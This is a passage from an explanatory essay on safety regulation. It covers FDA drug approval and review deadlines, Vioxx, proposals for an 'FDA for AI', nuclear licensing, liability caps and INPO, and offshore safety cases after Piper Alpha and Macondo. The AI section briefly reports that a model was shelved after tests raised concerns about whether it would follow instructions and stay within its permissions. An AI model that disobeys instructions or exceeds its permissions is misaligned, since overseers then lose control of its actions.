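| Permission to test on people | Sends the FDA its results and trial plan | The FDA, which has 30 days to object, or an ethics board |
| Phase 1 trial | Studies safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people | The company, the FDA or an ethics board |
| Phase 2 trial | Looks for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients | The same three |
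| Phase 3 trial | Compares the drug with a placebo or another treatment, often in 300 to 3,000 patients | The same three |
| Application and review | Submits all the evidence and pays a fee, now more than $4 million | The FDA |
| Follow-up after approval | Reports side effects and runs any further studies the FDA requires | The FDA or the company |

Independent experts often advise the FDA during the review, but the agency makes the decision. Some drugs take a shorter route. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 used an expedited pathway or had a special status, such as the one for rare-disease drugs. Under one expedited pathway, a company can win approval by showing an effect on a substitute measure, such as tumour size, before showing that patients live longer.

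### Why companies pay for tests they might otherwise avoid

In the earlier example based on Wagner's work, a company avoided testing its product because it expected to pay $3 million if it tested and only $0.5 million if it did not. Now suppose the product would earn $50 million before these costs and the company cannot sell it without the test. The company expects a profit of $47 million if it tests and nothing if it refuses, so it will pay for the test, even if no victim could ever prove what caused an illness and even if the company has too few assets to pay damages.

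Seidman cites evidence that drug manufacturers made broader claims for their products in Latin America, where regulators required less of them, than in the United States, and gave doctors there less information about the hazards. The threat of lawsuits and reputational damage was not enough to prevent this.

The requirement can also stop useful products. If the trials cost more than a drug is likely to earn, the company will abandon it, however much it would help the few patients who need it. High fixed costs favour large companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms as regulation tightened.

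### The drug-lag debate

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) gives the best-known estimate of these costs. Companies in the United States introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. It projected about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap between this projection and the actual number to the amendments.

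Having fewer new drugs might have helped patients if the missing ones did not work, so Peltzman looked for signs that companies had been misleading doctors before 1962. If they had, he reasoned, demand for a new drug would have dropped as doctors gained experience with it. Demand hardly changed over four years, which suggested that little money had been wasted. He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year because of the missing drugs and another $50 million because of weaker price competition, and saved perhaps $100 million by avoiding ineffective drugs. The net loss equalled a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

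Peltzman concluded that the amendments had worked like an arbitrary quota, cutting good and bad drugs alike. But some of the evidence in the paper suggests that the FDA was screening out some of the worst drugs. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, Peltzman classed 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70, though these numbers are small.

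The paper also leaves out safety, although the opinion article *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites it as evidence that the amendments did not measurably improve safety. Peltzman found no significant gain in safety in a longer study. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the amendments had prevented.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman attributed to the law everything his model could not explain. Companies might have run out of easy discoveries, become more cautious after thalidomide, or voluntarily adopted more expensive safety tests. To separate these causes from the effect of the law, they compared the United States with Britain, which had a very different regulatory system. New drugs per dollar of research fell in both countries, but about twice as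 far in the United States. The amendments therefore probably had a large effect, but not as large as Peltzman thought.

At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA denied that Americans were missing any valuable drug, and senators pressed Peltzman to name one. He named practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain. Two years later its manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. But the FDA had approved no new drugs for heart and circulatory disease between 1968 and 1972, partly because a single suspicious official could block them. By 1974 the agency had retracted its denial.

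The FDA had its own reasons for delay. Alexander Schmidt, its commissioner in the 1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing about its failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were so frequent it had not tried to count them. Regulators can expect blame when a drug they approved injures someone, but patients who die waiting for a drug may never know it could have saved them.

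### Review deadlines

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began paying fees that the FDA could spend on reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. If it missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

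Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether the FDA made worse decisions as deadlines approached. The agency found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, among drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 approved close to a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the other 226. The original figures were 14% and 3%. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

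The FDA had been unable to reproduce the original result. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official said the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter's revised figures put only 28% of drugs in that group, so the two sides must have counted differently.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) then analysed a larger set of drugs. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. When Congress shortened the deadline for ordinary drugs from 12 months to 10, the cluster of approvals before the deadline moved too. Among 337 drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal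 for safety reasons.

The shift in timing is strong evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides. The link with safety is less certain, because drugs that raise difficult questions may both take longer to review and be more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing drugs approved close to a deadline with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before deadlines existed, and found the same pattern. They suggest that the FDA has too little time as a deadline approaches to settle warnings and consult its advisers. They accept that the benefits of faster access to medicines may outweigh the harm.

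### How much proof to require

In a trial, a useless drug may appear to work by luck, or a useful drug may fail. Regulators usually set the threshold so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. A looser threshold would let more useless drugs through but reject fewer useful ones. The right balance depends on how harmful the disease is and what other treatments exist.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the harm that 25 of the deadliest diseases cause in the United States to calculate the best threshold for each, meaning the chance of approving a useless drug that regulators should accept. The threshold was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By these estimates, a uniform 2.5% threshold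 would be far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

These figures depend on how people weigh side effects against the disease, and patients may disagree about that. The calculation supports the claim that regulators should ask for less certainty when delay is especially deadly, but it doesn't show that the FDA should demand less evidence overall.

### What approval missed with Vioxx

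The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, most of them for less than a year. Trials of this size can easily miss a rare side effect. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, the chance of even one case occurring in a trial with 3,000 patients is only 26%. If 20 million people then take the drug, about 2,000 of them will have the reaction. An increase in a common illness is also hard to notice, because doctors expect some older patients to have heart attacks anyway.

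Merck's next large trial, VIGOR, tested whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The results, published in 2000, showed heart attacks in 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA had no power to impose a new label and spent months negotiating one, which appeared in 2002. Merck then tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, comparing it with a placebo, which could not have protected the heart. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

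David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, about twice its Vioxx sales in 2003. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* includes Vioxx among ten of 15 drugs for which the FDA overlooked serious reactions in its first review and the manufacturer hid evidence of harm.

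Merck ran both trials to support new claims for its product and learned about the danger incidentally. Once a drug is on sale, the company again has a financial reason not to look for harm. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require further studies and safety-related label changes after approval.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Several people have proposed a similar system for AI. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, wants one. In an interview covered by IT之家's *AI教父辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said it costs around a billion dollars to convince the FDA that a drug is safe, and that AI companies should face at least the same requirement. OpenAI had by then shelved its latest model after tests raised concerns about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. Under Hinton's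 proposal, a regulator would decide whether to release such a model, instead of the developer. Some bills in Congress would also require approval for the most advanced models.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed version of drug-style approval for the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before training a model on a large scale and again before releasing it, and would have to monitor it afterwards. The first approval resembles the FDA's permission to test a drug on people, and would matter if a model could cause harm inside the company before its release.

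The main objection to regulating AI like medicines is that regulators know what to measure in a drug trial. The company tests a fixed substance at a chosen dose in patients with a particular disease, and it can agree with the regulator in advance that the drug must lower blood pressure or help people live longer. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and other companies can add tools to it after its release. A drug also mainly endangers the person who takes it, while a model could help its user attack strangers, whom a trial with volunteers would not include.

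Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell raised related concerns in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that the product a regulator would approve is hard to define, that some harms are too poorly understood to estimate, and that many companies influence the risk. *Certified Safe* also lists the lack of reliable experiments and clear standards for release among the main obstacles.

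The contrast between medicines and AI is not absolute. The FDA does not control every use of a medicine, because doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for diseases it was never tested on. Approval also already works for AI with a narrow purpose: *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. For a general-purpose model, a regulator could ask about specific dangers, such as whether the model gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon, but somebody would still have to decide how much help is too much. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) similarly asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough if developers had to evaluate it before using it to build its successor, as some proposals would require.

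## Nuclear power: licences, capped liability and peer inspection

Like drug companies, the owners of American nuclear plants must satisfy a federal agency about safety before they can start operating. A 1957 law limits what they must pay if there is an accident. Since 1979 the industry has also run its own inspectorate, which does not publish the grades it gives.

### What the licence requires

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. An applicant has to analyse what would happen in accidents such as a break in a main cooling pipe or a loss of power to the site, and show that the public's exposure to radiation would stay within set limits. The applicant also needs a suitable site, trained staff, and plans for security and emergencies. NRC engineers examine the evidence, the independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises on it, and people living nearby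 can ask for a hearing. The NRC bills the applicant for its staff's time, so the company pays both to produce the evidence and to have it checked.

The NRC continues to inspect plants once they are running. Since the late 1970s it has stationed its own inspectors at them, usually at least two at each. These resident inspectors visit the control room, watch tests and repairs, read the plant's records and can go almost anywhere without warning. The NRC grades the problems they find from green (minor) to red (severe), and inspects a plant more closely if its results get worse. It can also order a plant to shut down, which is expensive even for a short period. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for each day it is shut.

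Some evidence suggests that careful licensing improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences. Longer reviews may have led owners to fix more problems, or the reactors that had them may have differed in ways the data did not capture, such as having more cautious owners.

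### Capped liability and a shared pool

Few companies wanted to build reactors in the 1950s if a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which guarantees some money for victims but caps what the industry has to pay. The table shows the layers of cover in 2025, using figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

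| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of private insurers, for an average premium of $1.5 million a year | $500 million |
| Shared pool | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that the first two layers may not be enough | The same owners, up to $7.9 million for each reactor | $750 million |
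| Anything more | Nobody automatically, but Congress must consider further relief | None set |

Owners pay into the shared pool only after an accident, and every large reactor's owner would pay the same amount (Congressional Research Service, 2025). They have never had to pay. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of what the first layer of insurance then provided.

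The three layers add up to a little over $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant would cost about ¥13.5 trillion, or nearly $120 billion. An equally costly accident in the United States would use up the whole fund and leave most of the damage uncovered. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018), while supporters say that victims might be paid later, or not at all, under ordinary tort law. Both can be right, because the pool holds more than many single owners could pay, but a very large accident would still leave victims with losses that nobody has to cover.

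The liability cap weakens a reactor owner's financial incentive to take care. Suppose an upgrade would halve the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident at one reactor, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected benefit is $5 million a year, but the owner gets very little of it.

| Who benefits | Expected saving a year |
|---|---|
| The owner, through its own payment into the pool | $8,300 |
| The site's insurers | $25,000 |
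| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $780,000 |
| Victims and taxpayers, who bear losses above the cap | $4.2 million |

The owner also has reason to be careful because an accident could destroy the plant. If the plant is worth $5 billion and uninsured, the upgrade saves the owner another $250,000 a year, but the owner still would not voluntarily pay $2 million a year for it. The liability cap contributes to this problem but is not the only cause. Even with unlimited liability, an owner with $20 billion to lose would save only $1 million a year, a fifth of the total benefit, because it could not pay damages beyond that $20 billion. Regulators therefore have to use the licence to require safety spending that the owner would not choose to make.

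*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar exchange for AI, in which developers would meet certified safety standards in return for a liability cap. On these figures, the cap would remove much of a rich developer's financial incentive to take care, so the exchange would improve safety only if the certification were demanding.

The pool also gives owners a reason to watch one another, because each owner pays the same amount whether an accident happens at its own reactor or at someone else's. If all 95 reactors are equally risky, a company that owns one is 94 times as likely to pay for another company's accident as for its own. A jointly funded inspectorate lets owners monitor one another and share the cost of inspections that benefit everyone.

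### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The industry set up such an inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Owners probably acted mainly because they feared that the public and the government would turn against every plant if another one failed. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, takes its title from this shared fate, and describes how the industry's members developed a common morality about safety and enforced it on each other. Devanney, a blogger who strongly criticises the NRC, argues instead that owners acted because they realised that the shared pool made them insure each other. The pool was probably a smaller reason, because in 1979 the most that an owner could owe it was $5 million for each reactor.

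The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked in about 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more on the report. They watched operators deal with simulated emergencies and looked at training, maintenance and whether the plant's staff learned from mistakes. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

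INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant the site had to shut down. About 40% of sites got a 1, and only 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. Other chief executives might then offer to lend the site some of their experts. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the sites with a 1 in front of all the guests.

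The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the industry, covers damage to the plants themselves and charges less to sites with good grades. It also requires owners to belong to INPO or show equally good oversight, and no owner has ever left. The NRC makes owners carry at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site, and Nuclear Electric is the only company that sells it. Owners therefore have little practical choice but to belong to INPO, although the law doesn't require it.

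Peer pressure can still be slow, and at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant the threat of embarrassment worked much better once the plant was shut and earning nothing. INPO reported serious problems there from December 1984, including employees sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987, and the company's leaders lost their jobs only in 1988, after INPO put pressure on its board.

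Secrecy helps INPO get honest information. Wagner's work on chemicals suggests that a company has a reason not to keep safety records if it expects them to end up in court. INPO shares lessons with other plants after removing the site's name, and tells the NRC about serious problems. But residents and investors cannot see the grades, so they cannot put pressure on a bad plant or check whether INPO has been too lenient.

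The industry's record improved greatly. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's president gave the oil spill commission in 2010. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at a typical reactor, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. Reactors' output had risen from 63% of their maximum in the 1980s to 91%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Most utilities also sold power in separate regions, so a company that helped a weak plant was rarely helping a competitor. A body like INPO for AI would not have this advantage.

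### Does pressure to make a profit harm safety?

From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of nationwide trends and fixed differences between plants, but it assumes that safety would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups. In a summary of the study, Hausman reports that unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation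 exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers found that the sold reactors also produced much more electricity after the sales, so the improvement did not come from running them less.

Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor was very profitable, so the new owners wanted to avoid anything that might stop it. Regulated utilities had less reason to worry about a shutdown, because their customers covered most of the costs.

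In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such studies. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that the sales did not worsen routine safety, but weak evidence that the sales improved it.

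They also cannot show how the risk of a catastrophe changed, which Hausman acknowledges is impossible to measure directly. She adds that the liability cap still leaves owners' incentives too weak, that the result depends on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. A study described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison similarly found no widespread safety lapses after the deregulation of American airlines and railways and British nuclear power, but warned that rapid changes in staffing and management could be dangerous.

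### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

The cost of a shutdown can also discourage an owner from looking for problems. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in reactors like Davis-Besse in Ohio, and its staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned refuelling stop, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure cooling water.

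The corrosion had developed over several years, despite resident inspectors and visits from INPO. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, pointed out to Congress that all the plant's NRC grades were green when workers found the hole. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. The plant then stayed closed for two years, which cost the company far more than an early inspection would have. A profit-seeking owner with perfect information would have shut it down sooner, but FirstEnergy knew much more about what a shutdown would cost than about the danger of continuing to run the plant.

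Fukushima was a much worse failure of the same kind. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry found in 2012 that the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cause a total loss of power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far above what the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and the regulator did not make them act.

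The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. This is a classic case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and relied on the companies for much of its expertise. Kierans and colleagues cite research describing a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan before the accident, which let problems persist while companies followed formal procedures.

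Under Japanese law, TEPCO was strictly liable for all of the damage from the Fukushima accident, with no cap. But it had to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security for the plant, and the government had to rescue it. So removing the American cap would not be enough to make owners take proper care. Prior approval is not enough either if the regulator will not act on its own concerns. Japan replaced its regulator in 2012 with one outside the industry ministry.

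### Did licensing make nuclear power too expensive?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC has the opposite fault. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. It blames the drop on an agency that guards against the most remote risks and charges by the hour for slow reviews. The order also makes Sunstein's point that blocking reactors has its own dangers, such as pollution from other power plants.

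Licensing was only one of the causes of the drop in construction. Growth in demand for electricity slowed in the 1970s, and utilities cancelled many reactors they had already ordered. The old process also required separate approvals to build and to operate a reactor, so a company could spend billions before knowing whether it could switch the plant on. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2009, the opening speaker noted that people often blamed this process for delays and extra costs, and that a one-step licence had replaced it. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received one-step licences in 2012, but they opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Faster licensing would help, but Vogtle's delays and extra costs came mostly from problems with construction.

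### The overhaul since 2025

Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cap the fees it charges for its time. He also told it to cut staff, reduce the advisory committee to the legal minimum, lighten its oversight of operating reactors and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress counted 27 rulemakings.

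Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that in October the NRC completed the first major change to the reactor regulations. Applicants can now use data from reactors that the energy or defence departments have tested, but must identify any differences that could affect safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the NRC also decided to start hearings before its staff finish their technical review and to complete most hearings within about a year. Neither rule lowers the standard for reactors. In November the agency limited the advisory committee's reviews to new designs and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

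A more fundamental proposal would change the rule that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the NRC wants to replace this rule with a system in which precautions increase as doses approach the limit. The agency and the industry expect doses to stay low, because working in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive. Some experts also think the current rule is too vague. Kathryn Higley, who heads the national radiation protection council, gave the example of a worker whose protective gear might cause heat stress more harmful than a small dose of radiation. But she also pointed out that the US limit for workers is 5 rem a year, while the international recommendation is an average of 2 rem. American workers' doses have averaged well below the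 limit under the current rule.

The change would weaken an important incentive. When the law requires every reasonable reduction, a company must keep improving for as long as the benefit justifies the cost. Under a fixed limit, it has no legal reason to do more once it is safely below that limit.

The NRC also has fewer people for this work. *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the agency lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. By July 2026, the agency had used neither of the new powers Congress had given it to hire people directly and pay them more. With fewer reviewers and a fixed deadline, the NRC could face the problem Carpenter identified at the FDA, where drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

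Even some supporters of faster licensing want more safeguards. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* welcomes many of the changes but asks the NRC to publish its staff's advice and its commissioners' votes, and to check how the new rules will work together. The two Democrats also asked what results would make the agency restore a requirement it had removed. Serious accidents are too rare to show early on whether that is needed, so the NRC would have to look for changes in more frequent measures, such as unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. Davis-Besse's green grades are a reason not to rely on those measures alone.

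## Offshore drilling: one well, many companies

A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, but an offshore oil well may involve one company that leases the seabed, another that owns the rig and several more that supply cement, drilling fluid or equipment. After explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, Britain began requiring companies to show in writing that an installation was acceptably safe before operating it. The United States had no such rule in 2010, when BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig.

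### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

The Piper Alpha platform produced oil and gas in the British part of the North Sea for Occidental, an American company. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first one, apparently without knowing that the valve was missing. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha, and this fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

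Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, and Occidental had been convicted over some of them. But Cullen thought the inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety, the energy secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). He also thought Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well.

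The Department of Energy was responsible for both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Cullen sharply criticised its safety inspectorate, the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported, and wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large plants on land, to take over. The government agreed. Hansard (1991) records that the department's offshore safety staff moved to HSE on 1 April 1991 and that the employment secretary became the responsible minister. Many of the same people therefore kept doing the work, but no longer under the department responsible for oil production.

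### What a safety case contains

Cullen's main proposal was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An offshore safety case describes the installation and identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, such as a gas leak or a blowout. It assesses how likely and serious each one is, and explains which equipment and procedures will control it. It also covers how the company manages and audits safety, and how people will shelter and escape if the controls fail. Independent specialists must check the most important safety equipment, though the company chooses and pays them.

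The company has to show that it has reduced the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". It must pay for another precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This British test requires more spending than the simple model of liability, in which a company stops when the next pound would prevent less than a pound of expected harm. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, a company would have to spend £2 million on a precaution that prevented £1 million of expected harm.

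Each installation has one company responsible for its safety case, as Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains. This is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig. The operator of a new platform must notify the regulator early in the design, when changes are still fairly cheap, and submit the full case before starting work.

The regulator then decides whether to accept the case. Acceptance means the company's methods should control the hazards if the company follows them. It does not certify that the installation is safe or transfer responsibility to the regulator. Operating without an accepted case is a crime, according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. The threat of a shutdown is also an incentive to comply. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*, a BP safety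 manager warned that failing to meet the new requirements could close a platform, at enormous commercial cost.

The first regulations took effect in May 1993, and operators finished putting them into practice in November 1995, according to *U.K. offshore safety regime raises new challenges*. Since 2015 HSE has shared the decision with the government, because *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define the regulator as HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly. In practice, this brought in the energy ministry's environmental officials.

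### Who controlled the Macondo well

BP held 65% of the lease on the Macondo well, in the Gulf of Mexico, and two partners held the rest. BP's engineers in Houston designed the well and decided how to drill it. Transocean supplied the Deepwater Horizon and most of its crew, and Halliburton designed, tested and pumped the cement. Two BP supervisors on the rig directed the contractors.

Delay was expensive mainly for BP. By 9 April 2010 the well was $60 million over budget and 54 days late, and each extra day cost BP about another $1 million, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). BP also risked losing the lease for another well if the rig didn't start drilling there by 16 May. Transocean earned a daily fee, so it had less to lose from a pause.

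The rock at the bottom of the Macondo well was fragile, so BP and Halliburton chose a light cement filled with nitrogen bubbles. If the bubbles merge before the cement sets, oil and gas can leak through it. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, found that two Halliburton tests in February had indicated that the mixture was unstable. Halliburton sent BP one of the results in March without pointing out the problem, and apparently never sent the other. A third test failed in April. Halliburton's staff then changed the test conditions and tried again, but they may have pumped the cement before they had the result, and BP didn't receive it until six days after the blowout.

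BP had enough information to justify waiting. One of its engineers had written that he preferred a cement recipe with more of one additive, despite "the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen". The contract described Halliburton's recommendations as opinions only, while under BP's own rules its engineers were not supposed to rely on a contractor's expertise. Each company could therefore treat the other as mainly responsible for checking the cement.

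The court found that the unstable cement did not cause the blowout, because the cement had leaked through a break near the bottom of the steel casing and settled in the wrong place. The missing test results are still good evidence of how the companies handled a known risk.

BP could have found the misplaced cement with a cement bond log, which uses sound to show where cement has set around the casing. A team from another contractor, Schlumberger, was waiting on the rig to run one. At a meeting on the morning of 20 April, a BP manager asked whether to run the test. Employees of BP, Halliburton and Transocean were present, and nobody said yes. BP sent the team home without running it because its written procedure did not require the test when no fluid had escaped into the rock during cementing.

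Several people had reasons to object. Halliburton's engineer had predicted that the cement would flow unevenly unless BP used 21 devices to centre the casing in the well, but BP used six. BP's senior drilling engineer, Mark Hafle, later told investigators that he had expected a bad cement job. The log would have taken 10 to 12 hours and cost about $528,000 by BP's estimate. The delay would have brought the total to about $1 million. The court found that BP had skipped the log mainly to save time and money, and that this was a substantial cause of the disaster.

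BP's supervisors and the rig crew misread a pressure test on the well. Heavy drilling fluid was holding the oil and gas down. Before replacing much of it with seawater, the crew ran a negative pressure test, which temporarily reduces the weight on the well to see whether anything leaks in. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero after the crew released it. They released it three times and it rose each time, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch. BP's supervisors then moved the test to a second pipe, where nothing flowed for 30 minutes because something had blocked it. Both pipes led to the same well, so the readings should have matched. The supervisors and the crew attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", an explanation no expert at the trial accepted, and decided the well had passed.

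About an hour later, one of the supervisors, Don Vidrine, described the readings to Hafle by phone. Hafle replied that a properly set up test could not show pressure in one pipe and none in the other. When the call ended, about 36 minutes remained to close the well before gas rose past the valves on the seabed. Neither man ordered another test, and there is no evidence that Vidrine told Transocean's crew about the call. The explosions killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees.

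Transocean's crew had the authority to stop work, and their lives depended on the result. Stronger financial penalties would hardly have given them more reason to be careful. They needed Hafle's opinion and training in how to read the test. The National Commission found that neither BP nor Transocean had formally provided that training.

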